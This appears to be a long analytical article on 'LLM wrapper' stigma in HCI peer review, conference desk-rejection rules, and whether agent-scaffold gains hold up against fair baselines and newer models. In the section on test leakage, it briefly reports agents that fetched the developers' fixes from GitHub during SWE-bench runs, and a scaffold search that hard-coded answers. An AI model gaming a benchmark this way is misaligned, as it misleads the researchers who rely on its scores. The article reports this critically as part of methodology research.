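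Felix Navarro and colleagues acknowledge that researchers with a grievance had more reason to volunteer, but the participants had a median of three such papers accepted and 1.5 rejected. The sample includes no reviewers who don't build these systems, and most of the evidence comes from participants' memories. Participants were reluctant to share their reviews, so the researchers obtained only five reviews and two rebuttals, and added four sets of reviews of their own papers. Ian Arawjo, one of the three researchers, had also taken a public position on wrapper papers before the study began. The interviews can show what reviewers mean by "wrapper" and how authors respond to it, but not how often it leads to a paper's rejection.

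### Four meanings of one word

Nearly all the participants brought up "LLM wrapper", always in connection with rejection or disparagement. The term also appeared in two of the sets of reviews, both times in a programme committee member's review. One member argued for acceptance because the paper "goes beyond an LLM wrapper". The other used the term to argue successfully for rejection, and noted that the outcome of the committee's discussion had depended largely on this point.

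Participants did not agree on a definition of "LLM wrapper". One applied the label to any system that integrates a language model, which would cover more than a third of the papers at UIST 2025. Another used it for systems that solve an already solved problem, a third for systems that don't need a language model, and a fourth for boring chat interfaces.

Felix Navarro and colleagues found four recurring ideas in these answers. The first was that authors had ignored earlier research or had not justified using a model. The second was that they had merely used a model to solve a problem. Participants thought this had been enough for publication around 2023, but that reviewers had since lost interest. The third was "thinness", which several participants used to mean that the system looked too easy to build. The fourth was resemblance to ChatGPT. Two participants who worked on chatbots found their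 papers unusually hard to publish because reviewers assumed that little effort had gone into the design.

Authors would have to answer each complaint differently. They can add missing literature in a revision, but a paper that only solves a problem still needs a finding. The complaint that a paper is thin is about how hard the authors worked, which is a poor guide to what readers learn.

Suppose a team builds a chat program for nurses to rehearse difficult conversations and finds that they practise far more when the program plays a colleague than when it plays a patient. The program is easy to build and looks like ChatGPT, so it is a wrapper in two of the four senses, but the finding is still valuable. One participant worried that in cases like this, the stigma leads reviewers to dismiss a useful insight into how people behave.

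### Effort, complexity and suspicion

If "wrapper" means "easy to build", the obvious defence is to show that the system was hard to build. Seven participants thought signs of effort, careful thought or complexity could help a paper get accepted. One described stressing how sophisticated the interface was and how difficult the prompt engineering had been.

This can backfire. Another participant, faced with a very complicated system description, began to wonder whether the complexity was necessary. On a companion website, *Guidelines for Reporting and Reviewing LLM-Integrated Systems in HCI*, the same three researchers list reviewers' typical thoughts. One is doubt that every component of a complex agent improves its performance, which they suggest answering with an ablation. Another is that a complex architecture won't matter once models get better.

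An author whose single prompt works well therefore has a reason to add planning and self-checking steps, and a reason not to test whether either helps. If an ablation showed that they didn't, removing them would make the system better understood but the contribution look smaller. The interviews show that some authors feel this pressure, but not that papers with more complicated systems are accepted more often. Establishing that would require comparing decisions on papers with similar results.

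Work on the parts of a system outside the model does not reliably protect an author from criticism either. One participant's reviewers asked why a system needed so much engineering when language models could already do so much. Two senior researchers had noticed that junior reviewers in particular dismissed such work by claiming, without checking, that a model could do it.

Fourteen participants thought reviewers now expected a technical evaluation, such as automated scoring or expert ratings of the model's output, as well as a user study. Before language models, a small user study had usually been enough for a systems paper. Reviewers have good reasons to want more, since a model that performs well in the examples shown may fail on other inputs, and people in a user study may favour a system simply because it uses AI.

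Felix Navarro and colleagues recommend a modest test on perhaps 30 to 100 typical inputs. In their made-up example, a system gives accurate feedback in 43 of 50 cases, or 86%. The standard error of that figure is

√(0.86 × 0.14 ÷ 50) ≈ 4.9 percentage points,

so the true rate could easily be anywhere from the high seventies to the mid-nineties. That is enough to expose a component that usually fails, but not to show that one prompt is slightly better than another.

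Some reviewers ask for much more. One participant reported spending about $20,000 on a technical comparison that reviewers required for acceptance. Another said reviewers suggested fine-tuning a model to strengthen the "technical contribution", although the paper's main claims did not depend on it.

Five participants also responded by deliberately playing down language models in their papers, and one team did not mention them until the implementation section. This is reasonable when the model is a minor detail. It is more worrying that some authors hesitated to describe how they had developed their prompts because they feared the process would look unsystematic. One said that the paper had left out a small prompt change that disrupted a workshop with real users, which a reviewer would want to know about when judging whether the system is reliable.

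### From a blog post to desk rejection

In 2024 Arawjo published a blog post titled "LLM Wrapper Papers Are Hurting HCI Research". According to the interview study, the post suggested that HCI conferences were receiving a flood of papers from machine learning and natural language processing that amounted to "LLMs applied to X problem", and that many of them engaged little with earlier HCI research. Crisan (2024) drew on experience of four programme committees to argue in *We Don't Know How to Assess LLM Contributions in VIS/HCI* that reviewers were not ready to assess language-model papers.

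Both were opinion pieces. One interviewee later described a paper that fits Arawjo's account. Its interaction design had nothing new, but it included a very extensive evaluation using standard metrics. The interviewee suspected that its authors had recycled it from a language-processing conference but, as a junior researcher, had been afraid to object, and the committee accepted it.

According to Felix Navarro and colleagues, the post influenced a new rule at UIST in 2025. Under the heading "Research Quality and Lack of Relevant Context", UIST told authors to show clear connections to existing research in HCI and related fields. Organisers could desk-reject a paper that failed to engage with relevant earlier work or gave too little detail about its methods.

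CHI followed with a more elaborate procedure. In August 2025 the organisers of CHI 2026 announced an "assisted desk reject" for papers with any of four faults:

- a grossly insufficient review of relevant literature
- grossly insufficient detail about methods, or a lack of conceptual clarity
- grossly insufficient data to support the claims
- a contribution much too small for the paper's length

Two committee members must agree to propose the rejection, the chairs of the relevant subcommittee can object, and the papers chairs make a final check. The authors receive a written explanation. Neither UIST's rule nor CHI's four criteria mention wrappers or language models.

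The main argument for these rules is workload. CHI received 5,014 submissions in 2025 and 6,730 in 2026, according to CHI 2026's *Papers Chairs' Welcome* (2026). The organisers feared that overloaded reviewers would write superficial reviews, or that qualified reviewers would run out. Early rejection also lets authors improve the paper and send it elsewhere sooner. Authors can also learn what is wrong with a paper from a rejection for missing literature, but not from the word "wrapper".

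CHI rejected 492 papers, about 7% of submissions, under the new assisted desk rejection procedure. That total is the sum of the subcommittee figures in *Insights Into the Papers Track (Assisted) Desk Rejections*, by Mayer, Freeman and Zaga. Of the 492, CHI rejected about 235 for missing context in the literature and about 179 for too small a contribution. It rejected another 485 papers under the ordinary rules on matters such as anonymity, format and scope.

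Nobody has reported how many of these papers described LLM-integrated systems, so the figures can't show whether the rules stopped the flood that Arawjo described. The subcommittee on computational interaction, a likely destination for papers from machine learning, had the highest rate of ordinary desk rejection, at 60 of 335 submissions. Two-thirds of those 60 were out of scope. If recycled machine-learning papers were among them, CHI's older rule on scope was already excluding some of them.

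UIST's *Call for Participation* adds CHI's four criteria to UIST's own rule for 2026. UIST used them more sparingly than CHI, on 57 of 1,259 submissions, according to its *Announcements* (2026). For 2027, CHI has made missing HCI context a ground for ordinary desk rejection. CHI 2027's *Papers Review Process* also describes an automated tool that assesses each paper on originality, correctness, novelty, importance and clarity. A committee member reads any paper the tool flags and decides whether to propose rejection, which two chairs must confirm.

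The authors interviewed objected mainly to inconsistent reviewers and rigid guidelines, rather than to desk rejection itself. Many wanted clearer standards but worried that strict ones would exclude legitimate kinds of HCI work. Some doubted that guidelines could do much about overburdened committees or reviewers with little HCI training. One participant accepted that some people dislike thin wrappers but insisted that a reviewer needs a scientific reason to reject one.

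A literature requirement largely answers that last objection. The rule on small contributions answers it less well, because a committee member who finds a system thin can reject it under that rule without writing "wrapper". Requiring several people to agree gives some protection, as does a principle of SIGCHI, the ACM's special interest group for HCI, that conferences should apply their reviewing criteria equally to all archival submissions. Holding only language-model systems to a higher standard of effort would be hard to reconcile with that principle.

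Committee meetings may help too. A senior researcher in the interview study suspected that standards had become less consistent as in-person meetings declined. UIST brought in-person meetings back in 2026 for the first time since 2019. At those meetings, committee members changed a recommendation on 15.2% of papers.

Arawjo and the other two researchers now recommend on their website that reviewers avoid the term "LLM wrapper" in formal reviews because its meaning is so subjective. This is compatible with the 2024 post's argument, since a reviewer can still object that a paper ignores decades of HCI research. Stating that objection directly is more useful than applying the label.

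### What carries over to machine learning

Ten participants blamed some of the trouble on a clash between HCI and more technical fields. HCI researchers value new forms of interaction and new knowledge about users, while reviewers from machine learning and language processing tend to look for technical rigour and better performance. One participant compared progress in language processing to climbing a hill, and HCI to creating new hills. Another said improving accuracy was the job of "machine learning people", while HCI researchers had to find the problems for them to solve.

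*Textoshop*, a system presented at CHI in 2025, lets people edit text with tools modelled on image-editing software, treating words like pixels and tones like colours. The paper reports no technical evaluation of its prompts because they serve only to make the idea possible to try, and Felix Navarro and colleagues consider this appropriate. A scaffold paper at a machine-learning conference usually can't justify the same omission. If it claims that an agent fixes more bugs, the measured performance is the contribution, so reviewers are right to examine the baseline closely.

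The complaint about technical evaluation therefore applies poorly to machine learning. HCI authors see such evaluation as an extra demand, but it is ordinary practice in machine learning, where the argument is about whether the evaluation was fair. HCI's desk-rejection rules don't transfer easily either, because they serve partly to keep out papers that belong in another field. A scaffold paper that cites no HCI research could break UIST's rule and still fall clearly within ICML's scope.

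Of the four meanings of "wrapper", resemblance to a chatbot matters least in machine learning, where reviewers seldom judge an interface. The complaint that a paper merely solved a problem is similar to the machine-learning complaint that it merely raised a score. The charge of thinness probably applies most directly, since sceptics of scaffolding also object that the work is easy. But machine-learning venues have written guidance that defends simple methods, and rejecting a paper only because it was easy to produce would go against that guidance.

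The incentive to add complexity could be weaker or stronger in machine learning. Researchers can use a benchmark to show that a one-line prompt works, which should reduce their need to look industrious. But extra components often add model calls, so without an equal-budget baseline, adding them might produce both a more impressive diagram and a higher score.

Researchers could find out how far the HCI findings apply by sorting the complaints about wrappers in ICLR's public reviews according to the four meanings.

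## Whether reported gains survive stronger baselines and newer models

Machine-learning researchers were misjudging the source of their gains before anyone built scaffolds around language models. Lipton and Steinhardt (2018), in *Troubling Trends in Machine Learning Scholarship*, cite a series of papers that credited their better scores to complex new network designs. Melis and colleagues later showed that the improvements had come from better hyperparameter tuning. With comparable tuning, the LSTM, a type of network that had hardly changed since 1997, performed best.

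Lipton and Steinhardt suspect that authors were trying to satisfy reviewers, who highly value technical novelty. An author who makes five changes at once and runs no ablations has done too little work, though it looks like more. Readers may adopt all five changes when only one mattered. Lipton and Steinhardt think the field might have learned more from the details of the tuning, without the distraction of the new designs.

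The same mistake can occur in scaffold papers, because an elaborate agent usually makes more model calls than the system it beats, and extra calls tend to raise scores regardless of how the agent uses them.

### Simple retries against elaborate agents

In *AI Agents That Matter*, Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2024) tested whether reported gains hold up by rerunning three high-scoring agents on HumanEval, a set of 164 short programming problems. LDB runs the model's code step by step to find bugs, LATS searches through alternative solutions, and Reflexion has the model write notes on what went wrong before it tries again.

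They also wrote three simple baselines, all of which use the example tests in the problem description. "Retry" calls the model up to five times, stopping once its code passes those tests. "Warming" does the same but gradually raises the temperature, so later attempts differ more from the first. "Escalation" starts with a small, cheap model and moves to a more expensive one after each failure. These are the averages over five runs, with the cost of attempting all 164 problems.

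| System | Accuracy | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 alone | 89.6% | $1.93 |
| GPT-4 with retry | 92.0% | $2.51 |
| GPT-4 with warming | 93.2% | $2.45 |
| Escalation | 85.0% | $0.27 |
| Reflexion with GPT-4 | 87.8% | $3.90 |
| LDB with GPT-4 | 93.3% | $6.36 |
| LATS with GPT-4 | 88.0% | $134.50 |

LDB tied with the warming baseline but cost 2.6 times as much. Reflexion and LATS scored slightly below GPT-4 alone, and LATS cost about 70 times as much as GPT-4. Kapoor and colleagues knew of no earlier paper that had compared its agent with any of the three baselines on HumanEval. They concluded that nobody had shown that planning, reflection or debugging caused the reported gains, since "scientifically meaningless methods such as retrying" could produce them too.

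The elaborate agents still had no clear advantage when Kapoor and colleagues repeated the comparison with the June 2023 version of GPT-4. They did this because the models in the first tests, from early 2024, were newer than the ones the agents were built for, and their training data might have included the problems. With the older model, the warming baseline scored 90.6%, LDB 91.2% and Reflexion 80.2%.

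HumanEval is a poor test of whether planning helps, though, because its problems are short and a score of 93% leaves only about 11 unsolved. Kapoor and colleagues left open whether such techniques help with harder tasks such as those in SWE-bench, where the agent must find the fault before repairing it.

### Matching the cost

Their figures allow an equal-cost comparison. One version of LDB, in which GPT-4 writes the code and the cheaper GPT-3.5 debugs it, scored 91.0% for $2.19. GPT-4 alone scored 89.6% for $1.93, so the debugger seems to add 1.4 points, or about two problems, for 26 cents.

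None of the baselines costs exactly $2.19, but a mixture of two can. Suppose a program handles each problem with warming with probability p, and otherwise with a single call to GPT-4. Its expected cost is

1.93 × (1 − p) + 2.45 × p,

which equals $2.19 when p is 0.5. The program is flipping a coin for each problem, and its expected accuracy is

0.5 × 89.6 + 0.5 × 93.2 = 91.4%.

The LDB debugger's 1.4-point gain has become a 0.4-point deficit. A better mixture uses warming for 88% of the problems and escalation for the rest. It also costs $2.19 and should score about 92.2%, 1.2 points more than LDB.

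Over five runs, this version of LDB ranged from 89.0% to 92.1%, so the differences could be chance and don't show that debugging did any harm. But an author who reported only the 1.4 points would have credited the debugger with an improvement that chance could also produce.

Authors also have to decide whether to match methods on dollars, tokens or model calls. Kapoor and colleagues recommend dollars for people choosing a product, because that is what they pay. But prices fall and differ between suppliers, so tokens or model calls are better for a comparison meant to last.

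Some gains hold up against stronger baselines. Kapoor and colleagues also tested DSPy, the prompt optimiser, on finding the Wikipedia articles needed to answer questions from the HotPotQA benchmark. With Llama-3-70B, the unoptimised program found all the right articles for 44.8% of questions, compared with 62.2% when DSPy chose examples for the prompt. Just telling the model how to format its search queries raised the score to 52.7%, accounting for nearly half of the gain. The same instructions lowered GPT-3.5's score.

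DSPy's examples more than tripled the running cost of the Llama program. Kapoor and colleagues then searched for examples that were effective and short, which cut the cost by 41% and kept the score at 60.1%. DSPy's gain was real, but part of it had a simpler cause, and much of the cost was unnecessary.

### Feedback that gives away the answer

The retry baseline uses example tests that anyone attempting the problem would have. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, pointed out that some early experiments on self-correction, in which a model reviews and revises its own answer, had used the correct answer to decide when the model should stop revising. A real user would not have that answer. Without it, revising usually made the models they tested less accurate, because the models could not reliably tell which of their answers needed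 changing.

Letting a model revise only its wrong answers can turn a loss into a gain, even if the model is no better at revising. Suppose a model gets 75 of 100 questions right, and revising corrects 20% of its wrong answers but spoils 10% of its right ones. If the experimenter lets it revise only the 25 wrong answers, it corrects five and scores 80. If it has to revise all 100, it still corrects five but spoils seven or eight, and its score falls to about 72.5.

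More generally, if a is the accuracy before revision, f the share of wrong answers that the model fixes and s the share of right answers that it spoils, accuracy changes by

(1 − a) × f − a × s.

Unaided self-correction raises a model's score only if f ÷ s is greater than a ÷ (1 − a), where a is the model's initial accuracy, f is the fraction of wrong answers it fixes, and s is the fraction of right answers it spoils. At 75% accuracy, the model has to fix wrong answers at more than three times the rate at which it spoils right ones, and at 95% it has to do so at more than 19 times the rate. As models improve, self-correction therefore has to get much better at telling wrong answers from right ones, or it will start to lower their scores.

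Huang and colleagues also tested multi-agent debate, in which several copies of a model answer a question, read each other's answers and revise their own. On GSM8K's mathematics questions, debate was more accurate than a single answer but less accurate than a majority vote over the same number of independently sampled answers. The benefit seems to have come from sampling several answers rather than from the discussion.

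*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, a later study by Google and MIT researchers, extended the comparison to agents that use tools. According to a summary in *Adaptive Agentic Scaling Framework (AASF)*, an article for practitioners, once a single agent got about 45% of tasks right, adding more agents often improved results little or made them worse. On tasks whose steps must happen in order, multi-agent systems could lower performance by 39% or more.

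None of this counts against scaffolds that give the model new information, such as a failed test result or a newly retrieved article. A model that only reviews its own answer may not gain any.

### Answers that leak from the test

A scaffold can also raise a score by giving the model part of the test. τ-bench measures how well agents serve simulated customers, for example by changing an airline booking under the company's rules. One of its official agents had worked examples in its prompt, and researchers later found that these overlapped with the test tasks, so some of its success may have come from seeing the solutions. Because the agent was official, others could have adopted it as a baseline, which would have made a new scaffold without leaked examples look worse than it was.

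Agents can also find the answers themselves. In early runs on SWE-bench Verified for *What Does a Harness Buy?*, Liu and Han (2026) let their agents use the web. In 71% of the trials with DeepSeek and Qwen models, the agent fetched the developers' fix from GitHub, so they discarded those runs and cut off network access. Otherwise, a scaffold with a better web tool might have appeared to be better at programming.

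An automated search for scaffolds may also write the answers into the code. *JAMS* (2026) describes an unconstrained search that produced hard-coded rules for a household-control task. The rules answered 96.9% of held-out cases correctly without calling a language model, but none of them applied on a different benchmark. The held-out cases did not reveal this problem because they came from the same task.

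In *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks*, Zhang, Motaali and colleagues (2026) found a similar weakness in a benchmark for collecting trade records. A script with no language model scored 96.8, while the agents using Kimi and Claude both scored 97.5. The standard scaffold handled retries, duplicates and submission, which the benchmark was meant to test. Running a baseline without the model takes little effort and would have revealed this before anyone ranked the models.

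Kapoor and colleagues argue that the held-out material should be as broad as the claim. For example, new bugs from the same twelve Python projects can support a claim about those projects, but a claim that a scaffold helps with programming in general needs tests on other projects, and preferably in other languages.

### Reruns and other controls

These faults persist in recent work, even though researchers know about them. *Measure Then Revise* (2026) criticizes studies of automatic scaffold design for often testing a scaffold on the tasks used to tune it, and for not always measuring the extra tokens it uses. It also cites a finding that only 22% of studies of recursive self-improvement examined more than one independent run of the whole procedure.

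Liu and Han reran the same scaffold as a control, which earlier comparisons of complete scaffolds had not done. They tested seven models in Claude Code, mini-SWE-agent and OpenCode, three scaffolds people use for everyday programming, and repeated runs with every model. On the 45 hardest tasks in SWE-bench Verified, switching scaffolds changed the outcome of a median of 13% of tasks, the same as rerunning one scaffold. The tasks that only one scaffold solved in one run were different from those that only it solved in the next.

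They also ran the rest of the benchmark with four of the models, which gave 12 pairwise comparisons of scaffolds. In eight, the data ruled out a difference larger than five points. Averaged over the four models, Claude Code beat mini-SWE-agent by 0.2 points, although it sends the model far more text at every step and has many more tools.

The choice of scaffold did make a difference in some cases. With Qwen3.8-27B, OpenCode trailed the other two by eight or nine points, apparently because it did not continue replies cut off at the length limit. With DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, OpenCode led mini-SWE-agent by 14 points on the hardest tasks over two runs. Testing only one of these models would have given a misleading picture of OpenCode.

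Liu and Han also reviewed evidence that such comparisons are fragile. In one study, scores from ten runs of an unchanged setup on SWE-bench Verified varied by up to six points. In another, a scaffold scored 19.1% with a minimal connection to the benchmark and 73.4% with a complete one, so beating the 19.1% version would be easy and uninformative. A third study followed 35 consecutive releases of one scaffold and found no significant gain with a fixed model, while token use nearly doubled.

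Sample size limits how small a gain a comparison can reliably detect. Liu and Han calculate that a comparison on 45 tasks would detect a 12-point difference only about half the time, while one on 445 tasks would detect a difference of about 5 points 80% of the time. Many published gains are smaller than 12 points, and some are smaller than 5.

*SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026) reports much the same pattern on 642 newer tasks. Two of its three open-weight models scored about the same in all three scaffolds, with a largest significant difference of 1.7 points. The third model, Inkling, scored 5.8 to 7.5 points lower in one scaffold than in the other two.

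These results show that mature scaffolds have become hard to tell apart on bug fixing. They are weaker evidence about whether scaffolds ever mattered, because every scaffold in Liu and Han's study, even the plainest, lets the model run commands and read the output. Earlier researchers had to work out that arrangement.

Other recent gains have held up on new tasks or new models. Hugging Face's *Don't Train the Model, Evolve the Harness* (2026) describes an automated search that rewrote the scaffold around a fixed open model for legal work. On test tasks the search had not used, the agent met 80.1% of individual requirements, up from 63.4%, but it still completed only 5.0% of tasks in full, up from 0%.

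*Agentic Harness Engineering* applied the same scaffold to three other model families, and their scores on a set of command-line tasks rose by 5.1 to 10.1 points. In its ablations, the gain came from tools, long-term memory and the code between the model and its tools, while the wording of the system prompt contributed little. If that holds more widely, the parts of a scaffold that give a model new ways to act will carry over to other models better than advice on how to think.

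### The bitter lesson

Even a gain that survives a fair comparison may not last. The usual argument for this comes from "The Bitter Lesson", a short essay published in March 2019 by Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning. *The Bitter Lesson for Harness Builders*, by dyb, quotes its claim that "general methods that leverage computation are ultimately the most effective".

Sutton draws his evidence from the history of AI, in which researchers in chess, Go and speech recognition repeatedly built their own understanding of the problem into their programs. This helped for a while, and the researchers found it satisfying. Then computing became cheaper, and programs that relied on large-scale search or learning overtook those with built-in knowledge. The lesson is bitter because the knowledge was often correct and the work on it was good.

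The lesson implies that a scaffold rule such as "explore, then plan, then edit, then test" will help a weak model and eventually hinder a strong one. The blogger dyb spent three years building a system of conventions, specialised agents and session templates, then decided to dismantle it for this reason.

The lesson does not apply to every scaffold. Search is one of the two general methods Sutton recommends, and a program that samples a hundred patches and tests each one uses computation the way he describes. Meta-Harness also replaces human judgement with search. Scaffolds that contain someone's opinion about how to do the task are most at risk.

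*Freehand* (Zeng, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tests the prediction with a scaffold that gives the model a command line, control over its own memory and a meter. The prompt is about 200 words long and prescribes no workflow. The model sets its own time limit for each command and edits its own record of the conversation, whereas other scaffolds apply fixed limits and automatically summarise the record when it grows too long.

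*Freehand* compares its new scaffold with Codex, Claude Code and Gemini CLI, the scaffolds that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google supply for their own models. The comparison covers 11 settings, drawn from five domains and three families of frontier models. The new scaffold scored higher in all 11, by an average of 5.1 points, at 49% lower cost. It also beat a scaffold that offered only a command line but kept a fixed workflow and fixed time limits. With weaker models, the companies' own scaffolds scored higher.

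If the two scaffolds were equally good and the 11 settings were independent, the new one would have a 1 in 2,048 chance of winning in all of them, so luck is an unlikely explanation. The new scaffold also cost less, so extra spending can't explain the result either. The bitter lesson predicts the reversal with weaker models.

But *Freehand* is itself a scaffold paper, and five points is a substantial scaffolding gain. Someone had to notice that fixed time limits and automatic summaries were holding strong models back. The result suggests that scaffolds should leave more decisions to models as models improve, and that the choice of scaffold still matters.

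Within days, a company called Workloft tried a small version of the experiment. In *The harness that decides least wins*, Alfred and Bob (2026) ran 64 jobs with a large and a small Claude model, Opus 5.5 and Haiku 5.5, in one prescriptive and one minimal scaffold. On ordinary tasks, both models passed everything in both scaffolds, and the minimal scaffold cost 13% to 17% less. The only failures were on a task that needed a 35-second build. The prescriptive scaffold, which stopped every command after 20 seconds, passed that task in one of four attempts, compared with all four for the minimal scaffold.

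The smaller model also did better with the minimal scaffold, so the test did not reproduce the reversal. It had little chance of doing so, because a scaffold cannot help a weak model with tasks the model already passes every time.

Other evidence weakly suggests that stronger models depend less on a custom scaffold. *Smart models probably don't need their own harness* (micjm, 2026) uses data from the company Ramp on 13 coding models, each tested in its own scaffold and in a generic one. GPT-6 Luna fell from 52.4% to 42.6% in the generic scaffold, while the much stronger Claude Fable 5.2 fell only from 73.4% to 73.0%. Across all 13, more capable models tended to lose less, but capability explained only 30% of the variation and the p-value was 0.051. Muse Wonder lost 0.8 points and GPT-6.1 Terra lost 9.8, even though their capability scores were almost equal, so how a developer trained a model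 may matter as much as how capable it is.

Scaffolding still helped one of the strongest models available on *RIFT* (2026), a benchmark in which agents rebuild interactive simulated worlds. On a sample of 30 tasks, the structured tools and frequent checks in Claude Code raised GPT-6 Astra's score from 39.71 to 43.82.

### The narrowing spread on SWE-bench

SWE-bench Verified has a long enough record to show how the range of scores has changed. With Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from 2024, *Satori-SWE* (2025) lists 33.6% for SWE-agent, 46.2% for AutoCodeRover, 50.8% for Agentless and 53.0% for OpenHands, a range of more than 19 points. *Task-Efficient Agent Evaluation Using Cached Traces* (2026) lists official entries of 73.2% for Opus 4 with a simple set of tools and 77.6% for OpenHands with Opus 4.5, a gap of only 4.4 points.

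The earlier and later comparisons use different scaffolds as well as different models. The two entries in the later pair also use different models from each other, so some of the 4.4-point difference probably comes from Opus 4.5. The earlier range has a similar problem, because the OpenHands entry used an updated Claude 3.5 Sonnet that Anthropic released under the same name in October 2024.

The range also depends on which entries are included. The software company EPAM has a score of 62.8% with Claude 3.5 Sonnet on the official list, which widens the earlier range to 29 points. EPAM's scores with that model had risen from 39.6% to 55.4% and then 62.8% in four months, so scaffold builders were evidently still finding large improvements at the time. The list also includes a score of 79.2% with Opus 4.5, only 1.6 points above OpenHands with the same model.

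Comparing entries with the same model name is fairer. Five 2025 entries with Claude Sonnet 4 range from 66.6% with SWE-agent to 76.8% with EPAM's scaffold, a difference of about ten points. The range with Claude 3.5 Sonnet was about 29 points.

Part of that narrowing is arithmetic, since a model that already fixes two-thirds of the bugs leaves less room for a scaffold to improve on it. Measured by failures, the best scaffold with Claude 3.5 Sonnet removed 44% of those that remained with the worst, because

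(62.8 − 33.6) ÷ (100 − 33.6) ≈ 0.44.

With Sonnet 4, the figure was 31%. The scaffold's influence still shrank, but much less than the raw scores suggest. For the two entries with Opus 4.5, the figure was 7%, though two entries are too few to establish a range.

The choice of scaffold still affects scores with some newer models. In *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, Starace (2026) found that a single recent model's scores differed by up to 28 points depending on the scaffold. *Concept dossier* reports that Claude Opus's score on CORE-Bench rose from 42% to 78% with a fuller scaffold.

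### A strong model and a cheap one

A trial from October 2026 shows a gain both disappearing and surviving on the same task. In *Are Harnesses Worth the Cost?*, Jain (2026) asked coding agents to build a service that searches a product catalogue, checks orders with another system and publishes messages. All the agents received a detailed written brief, and some also received formal specifications, worked examples and tools that tested their work as they went. Jain ran each version ten times and accepted a program only if it passed all 178 tests in a separate suite that the agents never saw.

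With GPT-6 Sol, a frontier model run at a low reasoning setting, all ten programs passed with or without the extra scaffolding. The scaffolding, which Jain had expected to save tokens, used 10.5 times as many, took almost three times as long and raised the cost of a run from about $0.41 to $2.68.

With GPT-6 Luna, a cheaper model, three of ten programs passed without the extra scaffolding and all ten passed with it. If the scaffolding made no difference, a gap that large in its favour would occur less than 0.2% of the time. The scaffolding no longer helped Sol, but it let Luna match Sol at about $0.27 a run, a third less than a run with Sol alone.

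Ten successful runs cannot show that Sol needs no help, because a system that succeeds only 75% of the time would pass all ten about 6% of the time. *Harnesses pay where models vary* (2026), a commentary published by an AI agent, notes that Jain also tested only one new program, with an unusually detailed brief. It adds that Jain introduced the instructions and the checks together, so it is unclear which of them helped Luna.

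The agents with extra scaffolding also had specifications and examples that the others lacked, so some of Luna's gain may have come from a clearer description of the task. A simple test would be to give the unaided agent the same documents but none of the checking tools.

### When training absorbs a scaffold

Strong models may need less help because developers have trained them to do what scaffolds used to make them do. Guo and colleagues call this internalisation. McAteer (2026), in *The Evolution of the Agent Harness*, expects models to keep absorbing parts of the scaffold and engineers to delete whatever the models no longer need.

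Researchers can deliberately train a model to absorb the gains from a scaffold. *AutoScaffold* (2026) uses a teacher model to write hints and other aids for a student model and revise them as the student learns. The researchers remove all of these aids before testing, so the results measure what the student can do alone. A scaffold used this way could contribute a great deal to a model's ability without appearing in the finished system.

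Measuring how much of a scaffold's advice a model has absorbed is harder. *TeachRSI²* (2026) tested a model before and after training, both with a full scaffold and with a minimal one that kept the tools but removed the learned advice. Accuracy with the minimal scaffold rose from 42.05% to 50.13%. The full scaffold's advantage shrank by only 1.59 points, so accuracy with the advice must also have risen, by about 6.5 points. Most of the gain therefore looks like general improvement rather than absorbed advice.

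Training a model on a scaffold's results may not always make the scaffold unnecessary. *Understanding the Benefits of Scaffolds through Computational Separations* (2026) examines cases in which a model can carry out every step of a procedure but cannot represent the whole procedure at once. The researchers added a backtracking search to a model, then tried to train another model of the same size to reproduce their combined behaviour. Their analysis suggests that the second model may need to be larger or to write out more reasoning steps. For such tasks, the scaffold supplies computation that the model lacks.

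Absorption can also make a model dependent on one scaffold. Liu and Han cite a study in which models trained on records from one scaffold lost up to 29 points when moved to another.

Sceptics can read all this as confirmation that scaffolds are temporary fixes. If next year's model makes a scaffold unnecessary, a paper about it will soon be out of date. Defenders can reply that developers need to know which behaviour to train, and that scaffolds let them find out with little effort. Step-by-step reasoning began as a prompt, and developers now train models to do it. Verbalized Sampling's prompt produced questions that made better training material. In cases like these, a scaffold can become unnecessary because it influenced how later models were trained.

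The defenders' argument works only if the scaffold led to the training, or at least identified the right behaviour. A model that learns by trial and error might have discovered the same habit even if no one had published the scaffold. Other scaffolds disappear because models no longer have the weakness they covered. For example, a program that repairs badly formatted commands is no longer needed once models format commands correctly, and researchers learned nothing from it that the error messages had not already shown.

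Researchers could sometimes tell these cases apart by experiment. Suppose the earlier rule, which makes an agent write a test before it may stop, adds four points with an old model and nothing with a new one. If the new model writes such tests unprompted, and its score drops when the scaffold prevents it from writing them, the rule's author had found a behaviour that good programming agents need. If the new model fixes the same bugs without writing any tests, the rule had only compensated for a fault in the old model.

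## How much of a benchmark score comes from the model and how much from the scaffold

When one model in one scaffold beats another model in another scaffold, we can't tell from the scores alone whether the model or the scaffold made the difference. Researchers can find out by running every model in every scaffold on the same tasks, which statisticians call a crossed design. Several teams did this in 2026, at least in part. With the model held fixed, they found that scores differed between scaffolds by anywhere from almost nothing to more than 40 percentage points.

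### A two-by-two example

Suppose two models attempt the same benchmark in a plain scaffold and an elaborate one, with these scores in per cent.

| | Plain scaffold | Elaborate scaffold | Scaffolding gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 40 | 55 | 15 |
| Model B | 60 | 62 | 2 |
| Model B's lead | 20 | 7 | |

The elaborate scaffold adds 8.5 points on average, and model B leads by 13.5 points on average. Statisticians call these averages main effects. The scaffold adds 15 points to model A's score but only 2 to model B's, and this 13-point difference is the interaction. Without an interaction, model B would also have gained 15 points and scored 75.

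Because the model and scaffold interact, there is no single correct figure for the scaffold's contribution. Moving from model A in the plain scaffold to model B in the elaborate one adds 22 points. If the model is changed first, it adds 20 points and the scaffold adds 2, but if the scaffold is changed first, it adds 15 and the model adds 7. A paper that tested the scaffold only on model A would report a large gain, and one that tested it only on model B would report almost none.

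Researchers often summarise larger tables by shares of variance. In this table, each model's average lies 6.75 points from the overall average, each scaffold's lies 4.25 points from it, and the interaction moves every score by another 3.25 points. Squaring these three numbers and dividing each square by the sum of the squares gives 61% for the models, 24% for the scaffolds and 14% for the interaction. Like any such shares, these describe only the models and scaffolds in the table.

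### Sampling error

Each score in a crossed table is an estimate. If an agent passes half of 50 tasks, the standard error of its score is

√(0.5 × 0.5 ÷ 50) ≈ 7.1 percentage points,

so the 95% interval runs from about 36% to 64%. The error grows with each subtraction. The difference between two independent scores has a standard error of about 10 points, and an interaction, which combines four scores, has one of about 14. If each score in the example came from its own sample of 50 tasks, the 13-point interaction would be smaller than its standard error.

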